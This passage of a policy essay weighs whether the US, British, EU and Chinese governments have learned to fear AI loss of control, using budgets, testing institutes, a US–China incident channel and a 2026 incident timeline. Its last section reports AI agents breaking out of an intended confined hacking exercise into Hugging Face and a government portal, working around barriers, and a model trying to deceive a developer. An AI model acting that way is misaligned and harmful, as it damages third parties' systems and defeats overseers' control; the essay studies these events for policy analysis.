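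Leaks fill some of the remaining gaps. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November about a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous weapons, which should begin operating by October 2027. The milestones it reports concern guidance to the forces, career fields, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander. None concerns testing, but a one-page memorandum is bound to leave things out, and the tests may have their own schedule.

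The American record looks worse partly because more people can examine it. Senators write letters, suppliers argue with the Pentagon in public, auditors question project managers, and reporters obtain memos. China's army faces no comparable public scrutiny, so the lack of reported failures there is almost no evidence that its rules work better. Foreign governments knew similarly little about Biopreparat until one of its directors left the country.

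## Budgets and capabilities given up

Outsiders can check budgets more easily than most military rules, because the American and British governments publish their spending plans, legislators vote on them, and auditors later examine the accounts. Spending is also harder to fake than words. A minister can warn about AI without taking anything from a colleague, but money spent on testers is money that another part of the government wanted, so it comes closer to a costly signal. Even so, the AI budgets of 2026 are easy to misread.

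### Announced, voted and spent

Governments often spend much less than they announce. In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Of this, $350 billion was a separate request, set out in the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The separate request included $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, and Republicans hoped to pass it by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority.

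Most of the $102.5 billion would pay for drones ($53.6 billion) and government-owned AI infrastructure ($46 billion), according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee put far less into its own bill, $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that about $3 billion of that would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone programme on which officials had planned to spend nearly $55 billion.

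*Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that by the end of October defence officials were working on a total closer to $1.1 trillion. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that Trump demanded the full $1.5 trillion again on 2 December, but that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end. Congress had passed only a stopgap that runs out on 11 December. The April request is therefore good evidence of what the administration wanted, but not of what the United States will have.

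British budget figures shrink for other reasons. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government departments, found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. DSIT runs the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release. Under the department's spending estimate for 2026–27, allocations may change during the year, so even the sum Parliament approves for a purpose is provisional. DSIT lets ministers move money that other programmes have not spent.

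HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a press release of 24 October, promises the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million but does not say over how many years, though it gives a three-year period for the £23 million going to an institute for AI economics. The AI Security Institute had already received £240 million in the government's 2025 spending plan, or £60–80 million a year if the money covers three or four years. The new money would more than double its annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by half or less if spread over four.

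The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There are three defensible figures for its 2026 budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. NIST's budget office gives $11 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million because CAISI can also draw on part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

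### What the money is for

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to slides from NIST's budget office (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Raising CAISI's budget while cutting the laboratory programmes is a stronger sign of priority than raising budgets across NIST would be.

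The first aims the slides list are the acceleration of AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and "dominance over foreign competitors". They then mention tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and the analysis of Chinese models, but not loss of control. Officials in the invented Country A, who tested models to deploy them sooner, could have written the same request. The increase was also not a reaction to the most alarming models of 2026, since the Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

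The British package has a similar problem. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported it in the context of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Besides the £120 million for the institute, the Treasury's list of security measures includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in vital infrastructure. Counting all of these as AI safety spending would more than triple the £120 million. These programmes may well protect people from criminals and epidemics, but they mostly use AI as a tool against other dangers and would do little to show whether a model was deceiving its engineers.

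Budget labels are just as unreliable for military AI spending. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that, according to Pentagon officials, $70 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons would go to existing systems and technologies. Much of the "autonomy" money may therefore buy fairly ordinary aircraft. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* reports $58.5 billion for AI, but that category also covers battlefield command networks.

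Name changes also make budgets harder to compare across years. After the September order to write "super intelligence", the Pentagon's main AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, so a search of future budgets for "artificial intelligence" may falsely suggest that spending collapsed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts asked the office in November to publish more of the information that its predecessor used to supply.

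### A ratio of testing to capability

A simple measure puts safety budgets in proportion:

spending ratio = public spending on testing and controlling AI ÷ public spending on acquiring AI capability

A ratio of 0.1 means a government spends ten cents on testing and control for every dollar it spends on getting more capable systems. Both sums must come from the same government and year.

For 2027, the US administration requested $28 million for CAISI and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, a ratio of about 0.0006, or six cents for every $100. Including drones in the AI total halves the ratio. This is the best available estimate of the administration's intentions, but neither sum has been enacted. The 2026 figures are actual budgets, but they are less complete. CAISI received $10 million, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had about $225 million, according to *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion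 Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. That gives a ratio of 0.04, but the true figure must be lower because the group was only one of many programmes buying AI.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that Britain's 2025 spending plan gave DSIT £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute. The rest includes money to expand researchers' computing capacity twentyfold and up to £500 million for a unit that invests in British AI companies. If all of the remaining £1.76 billion counts as capability spending, the ratio of the institute's funding to capability spending is 0.14. The years these sums cover are missing, but this probably doesn't affect the ratio, since both belong to one settlement.

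The October announcement would raise the British ratio to 0.19, if the government spends the new money over the same period as the old. This calculation adds the institute's £120 million to the numerator, and £138 million for AI companies, public purchases of AI research and a chip design academy to the denominator.

| Government and basis | Testing and control | Capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
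| US, 2027 request, AI infrastructure | $28 million | $46 billion | 0.0006 |
| US, 2027 request, AI infrastructure and drones | $28 million | $99.6 billion | 0.0003 |
| US, 2027 request, civilian supercomputers only | $28 million | $1.2 billion | 0.02 |
| US, 2026, one drone programme only | $10 million | $225 million | Below 0.04 |
| UK, 2025 settlement | £240 million | £1.76 billion | 0.14 |
| UK, with the October 2026 additions | £360 million | £1.90 billion | 0.19 |
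| China | Not published | Not published | None |

Britain's ratio is more than 200 times the first American one, but that comparison is unfair. The American figure is mostly military, while the British one leaves out the Ministry of Defence, whose AI spending has no published total comparable with the institute's budget. Including it would lower the British ratio by an unknown amount. A fairer comparison uses civilian spending in both countries. The newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* reports that the American request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Energy Department laboratories. Using that figure, the American ratio is about 0.02, and Britain's is still roughly six times higher. The gap would widen if more American programmes were counted, such as the $5 billion the White House pledged in July for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S.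 pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Federal research funding as a whole was due to fall, so the administration was willing to give up other science for more AI.

The American ratio's numerator is also incomplete. It omits the rest of NIST's work and whatever the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories spend on testing their own systems, some of which is secret. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, puts NIST's AI research and measurement at $55 million in 2026, including CAISI's $10 million. Using the $55 million figure would make the ratio more than five times larger, but it would still be tiny.

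Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Six times CAISI's $15 million is $90 million, or a little under £70 million at $1.30 to the pound, which fits the estimate of £60–80 million a year for Britain's budget. The British institute seems to spend nearly twice as much per employee as CAISI, perhaps because it spends more on computing time and outside research.

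No usable Chinese figure exists for either half of the ratio. China publishes a total defence budget that doesn't list AI separately, and it publishes no budget for testing or controlling frontier models. Much of its support for AI comes through provincial governments, state banks and investment funds that mix public and private money. Trump claimed in December that Chinese military spending exceeds $4 trillion with subsidies, many times what Beijing reports. A ratio based on either number would reflect its author's assumptions rather than actual spending.

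### Why a low ratio proves little

Testing costs far less than computing hardware. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. Most of that is salaries, and computing would add only 8 per cent to the cost of staff and overheads. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the proposed spending on AI infrastructure. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, the institute calculates, it would spend $850 million, still less than 2 per cent of the infrastructure spending. A government that had fully absorbed the risk of losing control of its systems could therefore have a very low ratio of testing to infrastructure spending.

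The trend in the ratio is more informative than its level. Between 2026 and the 2027 request, CAISI's budget would more than double, while the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's would rise from $225 million to $54.6 billion. Spending on testing would therefore fall from about five cents to a twentieth of a cent for every dollar spent on that one programme. CAISI's increase would suggest growing concern only if considered alone.

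The direction of a change in the ratio can also mislead. If Congress gives the drone group only the $3 billion in the Senate bill, the ratio will be about 18 times higher than the administration intended, because Republicans lacked the votes and not because anyone became more cautious. An observer has to find out who changed the ratio and why before treating the change as evidence of learning.

### Costs that others bear

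A stronger test is whether the risk has led a government to delay or give up an AI capability it wanted. The government must have been able to get the system, had a use for it, and held back because of what the system itself might do. President Carter's decision not to reprocess plutonium at home met the first two conditions. Gorbachev's 1988 offer to withdraw tank divisions was informative for a similar reason, since a state planning an attack would have wanted to keep them. Several policies from 2025 and 2026 look like such sacrifices but are not.

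Chip export controls are the most important case. They slow the development of powerful AI, but in China rather than at home. American chip companies lose sales, but the controls protect a lead that the government wants to keep, so they are consistent with fearing a rival's AI. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That is about 15 times the sum requested for CAISI, although the bureau polices much more than chips.

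The politics of late 2026 confirm that the controls are meant to keep chips out of China. Officials had come to suspect that a former executive at a large customer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the scandal led members of both parties to seek stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. They were worried that chips were reaching China, and tighter controls would have no effect on an unsafe model trained in Texas or California.

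Companies, not governments, bore the losses from the training pauses of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. These pauses are evidence of what OpenAI's managers feared, but they would be evidence about the US government only if an agency had ordered them or had refused to use the company's models until it was satisfied with the safeguards.

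Governments also give up or delay AI capabilities for reasons unrelated to AI risk. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for connecting new data centres to its electricity grid. The pause could slow the construction of AI computing capacity, and a count of "AI moratoriums" might include it, but it concerned the grid, and officials would have had the same reason to pause connections for steel furnaces. Likewise, if Congress does not fund the Pentagon's AI infrastructure, the United States will have given up a $46 billion capability because of a budget dispute.

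The Pentagon deliberately gave up one AI capability when it blacklisted Anthropic, accepting the loss of some of the most capable models available to avoid the company's safeguards. This is good evidence that officials strongly wanted to decide for themselves how to use AI. If anything, it is weak evidence that they had not learned to fear it.

### The nearest cases

Transformer reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Both steps held back leading American products while official policy was to win the AI race. They are the closest thing on record to a government delaying a capability because of its dangers.

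They still fall short. The companies and their customers bore most of the cost. The decision on Anthropic's models came out of what Transformer calls "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested a model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little effect. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic. An official could have supported the restrictions out of fear that models might escape control, fear of Chinese hackers, or dislike of the company. The likelihood ratio is probably no higher than the 1.5 assigned to the invented speech, even though the action was far more dramatic.

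Slow adoption can also be mistaken for caution about AI risk. The Institute for Progress reports that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The institute describes this as a failure of preparation, and nothing suggests that the agency had decided to wait.

There is no public record of the American, British or Chinese government delaying or giving up an AI system it wanted for its own use because the system might escape control. Britain has increased its spending on testing without giving up any capability, and the October package funded both testing and capability. DSIT reports that its institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, which gives ministers plenty of information they could act on, but testing requires little sacrifice from the government until someone has to accept a bad result.

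Washington has probably had chances to give up a capability because of AI risk, since federal agencies use models from the companies whose systems caused the incidents of 2026. The lack of a known case is therefore slight evidence that it has not absorbed that risk. This should count for less than the missing costly step in the worked example, because the public might not see a real sacrifice. A Pentagon manager who cancels a project after its system evades a shutdown test may record only that it did not meet requirements, and the public would just see a smaller budget line.

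## Institutions and staff

If a manager cancels a dangerous project and leaves no record of her reason, her successor may start it again. A government, and not just its current staff, has learned a lesson once officials who never had the experience act on it. That depends on things like forms, filing systems and promotion rules. Outsiders cannot see all of these, but they can usually find out who works for an agency, who its head reports to and what it has the power to do.

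### How a lesson outlasts the people who learned it

In *Organizational Learning* (1988), Barbara Levitt and James March wrote that organisations learn "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". They used "routines" to mean written rules as well as the conventions, technologies and shared beliefs that newcomers pick up from colleagues.

Suppose a tester at an AI institute discovers that a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test. Her colleagues can add a step to the standard test, so that later testers look for the behaviour even without knowing about her discovery. They can also write a report, which helps only if somebody has a reason to read it. Her superiors can hire and promote people who are good at this kind of testing. That works slowly, but ambitious people study whatever gets them promoted, and they later train their juniors. Legislators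 can make the check a legal duty, so that skipping it requires breaking or changing the law.

All of these methods preserve what people do better than why they do it. A tester can follow a checklist without believing in the danger, and may fill it in carelessly. Levitt and March also described two ways in which routines can mislead. In superstitious learning, people credit their methods with a result that had other causes. A ministry might credit its procedures for two years of smoothly running AI systems when the systems had only been given easy work. In a competency trap, people become so practised at an inferior method that a better one looks worse whenever they try it. Testers who had spent years asking models dangerous questions might continue even after the models could recognise the questions as tests.

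### A danger that stayed out of the war plans

Routines also affect what officials leave out. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden asked why American nuclear planners spent about half a century calculating the blast damage their weapons would do while ignoring fire damage. They had plenty of evidence about fire. American bombers had burned down much of Tokyo in March 1945, and fire destroyed a large part of Hiroshima that August. For large modern weapons, fire would often destroy a wider area than blast.

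Eden traces the omission to habits older than the bomb. American air planners had prepared for precise attacks with explosives on factories and other important buildings, and they relied on engineers who knew how buildings collapse. After the war these specialists collected data on blast, wrote handbooks that rated targets by their resistance to it, and trained others to use them. Fire specialists had also worked on the wartime raids, but they had no comparable office or handbook to preserve their knowledge. Planners came to think fire was too unpredictable to calculate. Eden argues that it seemed so partly because few people had money to study it. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a way to predict fire damage, and military planners considered adopting it but dropped the work in the early 1990s.

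Any planner could have said that nuclear weapons start fires, so leaving fire out of damage estimates required no concealment. The omission made each weapon look weaker and so helped to justify buying more, which suited the air force. Eden nevertheless thinks habits of thought explain the omission better than self-interest does.

The definition of an AI incident in Trump's June memorandum has a similar gap, because it leaves out systems that competently do something unauthorised. Pentagon officials have heard of that danger, as Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment shows. An outsider should ask whether anyone in the department is assigned to deal with it and has a budget and a method for doing so.

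### Offices that exist for show

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often create offices and procedures because the people they depend on expect to see them. If these would get in the way of the real work, managers keep them separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In schools, one of their examples, administrators carefully check teachers' certificates and the hours pupils attend, but seldom look at what the pupils learn.

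Managers who have decoupled an office tend to describe its goals vaguely, avoid inspecting its results and count its activities. A decoupled AI institute might publish the number of models it has tested and the conferences its staff have attended, but no example of a test that delayed a launch. Its staff may be sincere and excellent, so the quality of their research doesn't show whether the institute is decoupled. An office that a government founded for show can also gain influence over policy, as happened to some extent when China's arms control specialists began to influence Beijing's commitments.

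### An agency that lasted 37 years

President Kennedy signed the law creating the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961. The agency gave arms control a permanent staff, separate from the armed forces and the weapons laboratories. The law made its director the principal adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state, and its staff worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the strategic arms talks with Moscow.

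Formal access to the president did not guarantee influence. Gerard Smith, the agency's director, led the American delegation to the strategic arms talks from 1969, but Henry Kissinger negotiated important parts of the 1972 agreements through a private channel that Smith did not know about at first. After the agreements, the Nixon administration cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials. In 1975 Congress required the government to submit statements on how proposed weapons would affect arms control. Members of Congress complained that the early statements were perfunctory, so the requirement came close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

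The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency survived seven changes of president. In the 1990s Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, pressed to merge it into the State Department. The Clinton administration agreed in 1997, while it needed his cooperation on the Chemical Weapons Convention. With the Cold War over, the merger could be defended as a sensible reorganization. The agency closed on 1 April 1999, and six months later the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The closure probably did not cause that defeat, since most Republican senators had their own reasons for opposing the treaty, but it left arms control without an agency head whose main job was to argue for it.

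Some of the organisation's work continued after it closed. The law still requires an annual report on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and the State Department now writes it. Many of the specialists also kept their jobs under a different name. So when a government closes an AI institute, an outsider should find out where its staff, files and legal duties have gone before concluding that officials have abandoned the lesson.

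### What to ask about a new body

A new institute for evaluating AI needs access to models before release, and preferably to the models a laboratory uses internally, with safeguards switched off where a test requires it. Testers who see only the finished product learn about the harm it might do to customers but little about what happened in the laboratory.

The state also needs technical staff who can tell when a developer is wrong and can say so without risking their careers. Turnover is a problem because a laboratory can pay several times a government salary, and testers who expect to work for a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it.

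Power to delay or forbid a release is the rarest of these qualities and the best evidence of a government's priorities, because ministers who grant it accept that it may be used to block something they want. An advisory body can still be influential if its head reports to the people who decide, but they can easily bypass that person, as happened at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Survival under a new leader is informative because the successor has no reason to protect a body that a predecessor created mainly for show. But a body might survive only because nobody finds it troublesome, so it also matters whether it kept its original tasks.

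### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Critics feared it would also stop studying risks from the models themselves, but the new name did not reflect the full range of its work. Its research agenda still included loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research.

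The institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, and in 2025 the prime minister made its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. But its staff test models before release only because developers let them, and they cannot order a developer to delay a release. Ministers have not asked Parliament to change this, so the institute is better evidence that the British government wants to understand the danger than that it would act on a bad test result.

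The American institute dates from the same months. President Biden's administration placed it in NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told it to test for "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology. In this case the aims changed along with the name, and loss of control was not prominent among the new ones.

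CAISI's staff have nevertheless found serious faults in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that they had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together let an attacker take control of a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI said its engineers fixed the flaws within a day. This is good evidence of the staff's technical skill but weak evidence of the government's concern, because the company also wanted the flaws fixed. The centre's best-known public report that month was on the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models its testers found far easier to hijack than American ones.

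Crowell & Moring note that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release. Such a scheme gives officials access for as long as the companies find it convenient. *India Narrative*, in a report summarised by IANS, argues that until Washington can assess advanced systems independently, it will depend on assurances from the companies that build them. That overlooks what CAISI's engineers can already do, but the centre is small. When it tested one of the models that Washington restricted in 2026, the result apparently had little effect on the decision to restrict it.

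### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. No other body discussed here has both a stated concern about loss of control and the legal power to take a model off the market.

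That power is still limited evidence of what European governments believe. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so European officials can regulate them without holding back many European products. The Act also exempts military systems and, in general, research and testing before a model goes on the market. The office is part of a Commission department that also promotes European AI. It employed more than a hundred people by 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of the largest models. Commission investigations of technology companies often take years, so a recall or a fine after four months would be unusually fast. A better test will be how the office acts when it has a strong case against a European company.

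China divides these functions among several organisations. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country to foreign institutes. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, including loss of control, and the laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. The association's members thus have technical staff and access to some models, but no power to stop a release.

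The Cyberspace Administration of China can block public AI services by refusing to register them, but its testers mostly look for forbidden content. As far as outsiders can tell, the people best able to recognise a model that escapes control therefore cannot block it. Party leaders could quickly connect the two groups, and they do hear from specialists. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at its session on AI in April 2025. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012, so it is not yet known whether these arrangements would outlast him.

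### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, around 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. Its three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the members also include Vice President Vance, Hegseth and Bessent. The group has direct access to decision-makers because its members are largely decision-makers themselves.

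It is much weaker on technical staff. Clayton was a corporate lawyer, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, then a federal prosecutor. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that he helped found his law firm's cybersecurity practice, which is relevant to theft and hacking but less so to how a model might deceive its testers. The Force could borrow engineers from CAISI, and it will be worth checking whether that happens.

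Officials cited by the Wall Street Journal said the Force would leave industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' summary of the report. Under its charter, the Force is to review how the government hears about hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing authorities. Recommending a new power to stop a dangerous model would seem to fall outside that brief, although The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* says the group is also supposed to consider what responsibility the federal government should have. Its members do have powers through their own offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael's department can refuse to buy a system, though it is also one of the most eager customers.

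Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with those risks. He was describing the danger of AI in a rival's hands, and he saw speed as the protection. In an interview published the day before the announcement, Bessent called warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. Neither remark rules out a worried report in February, since both men were also speaking to the public and to markets. But the remarks make it less likely that Trump created the Force because its leading members feared losing control of American systems.

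Trump can extend the Force or hand its functions to an agency. A transfer to a permanent agency with its own engineers would be a better sign than an extension, because a committee of busy cabinet members can continue to exist without holding useful meetings.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no more until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. On 20 September, during trade talks in Manhattan, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The first session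 of the new dialogue took place within the same round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, so as to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

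The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The other known result is an understanding, described by Bessent the next day, that a human must take part in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account but did not refer to military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The evidence for the understanding is therefore one American official's description of a conversation.

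The next round of the expert dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave its date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

The incident channel could be the most informative evidence of learning. A government that warns a rival about a failure in one of its own models has to accept that its systems can fail, and it gives the rival something to use against it. One real warning would be stronger evidence than any speech. An agreement to set up a channel is much weaker evidence, because a government that wanted to hear only about its rival's failures would also sign it.

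The agreement is also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The nuclear precedents were more specific. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline specified the teleprinters and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line was working about ten weeks later. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel was about ten weeks old in early December, but diplomats had negotiated the hotline for months before they signed, and officials may have settled details of the AI channel without publishing them.

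Another weakness of the AI dialogue is its place inside the trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury helped write the chip restrictions that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Both men have easy access to their presidents, which helps in a crisis. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the two sides quarrel over tariffs, they may suspend the AI talks along with the rest, much as Chinese officials once tied their non-proliferation pledges to the state of relations with Washington. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the new chip restrictions, which is mild evidence against this fear.

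Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from key agencies in both countries, who would share information without bargaining over concessions. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the next round of talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Engineers can compare tests without much political authority, but talks on developers' duties would need officials who could impose those duties at home, and Washington has so far preferred to leave them voluntary.

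| Body | What it can do | What it has done | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that developers share, and advise ministers | Tested more than 30 advanced models | Kept by a new government, with a new name |
| US CAISI | Test models under voluntary agreements, and write guidance | Found flaws in an OpenAI product; published tests of Chinese models | Kept by a new president, with a new name and new aims |
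| EU AI Office | Demand information and test models; the Commission can fine developers or order a recall | Oversaw the 2025 code of practice | Founded in 2024 and written into EU law |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represent China abroad and share research | Members tested models and published a risk framework | No change of leader yet |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Refuse to register AI services for the public | Registered hundreds of services | No change of leader since its AI rules began |
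| US Super Intelligence Force | Recommend steps under existing authorities | Report due around 1 February 2027 | Set up for 120 days, with a possible extension |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Exchange testing methods and warnings | Held one session in September, with another due on 27 November | Tied to the trade talks |

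## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

If states learn from experience, the AI incidents of 2026 should have changed some officials' minds. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents were doing a hacking exercise that OpenAI meant to confine to its own network, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In June, another OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, the government said the agent saw no personal information. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered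 real companies' systems during security tests, which the three companies blamed on test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Officials could draw two lessons from this. Some critics of the industry blame careless security, which calls for better network settings. The Hugging Face case also supports the more worrying conclusion that AI systems can escape control, because the agents worked around barriers that OpenAI had put up. OpenAI itself attributed the attack to misaligned behaviour. An official who now wants laboratories to check their firewalls has learned about the security problem but may still not believe that control can be lost.

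### The order of events

The table lists the incidents beside the main official measures. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) gives the date OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Official measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | | Trump signs an order on voluntary review of frontier models |
| June | | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
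| 18 June | OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | |
| 6 July | | Illinois's governor signs a law on safety audits |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role | |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports break-ins at three organisations | |
| 2 August | | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin; information requests follow later |
| 4 August | | Companies agree to a review framework under the June order |
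| 5 August | Meta reports a break-in | |
| September | | California's governor signs new AI laws, including one on auditors |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins, all in May | |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister reveals the Medicare incident | A parliamentary inquiry follows |
| 25 September | OpenAI reports unexpected activity on US government websites | |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
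| 30 September | | Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission probe |
| 23 October | Anthropic reports that a model tried to deceive a real developer during a test | |
| 3 November | | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 3 December | | Officials and the Accord's signatories set deadlines |

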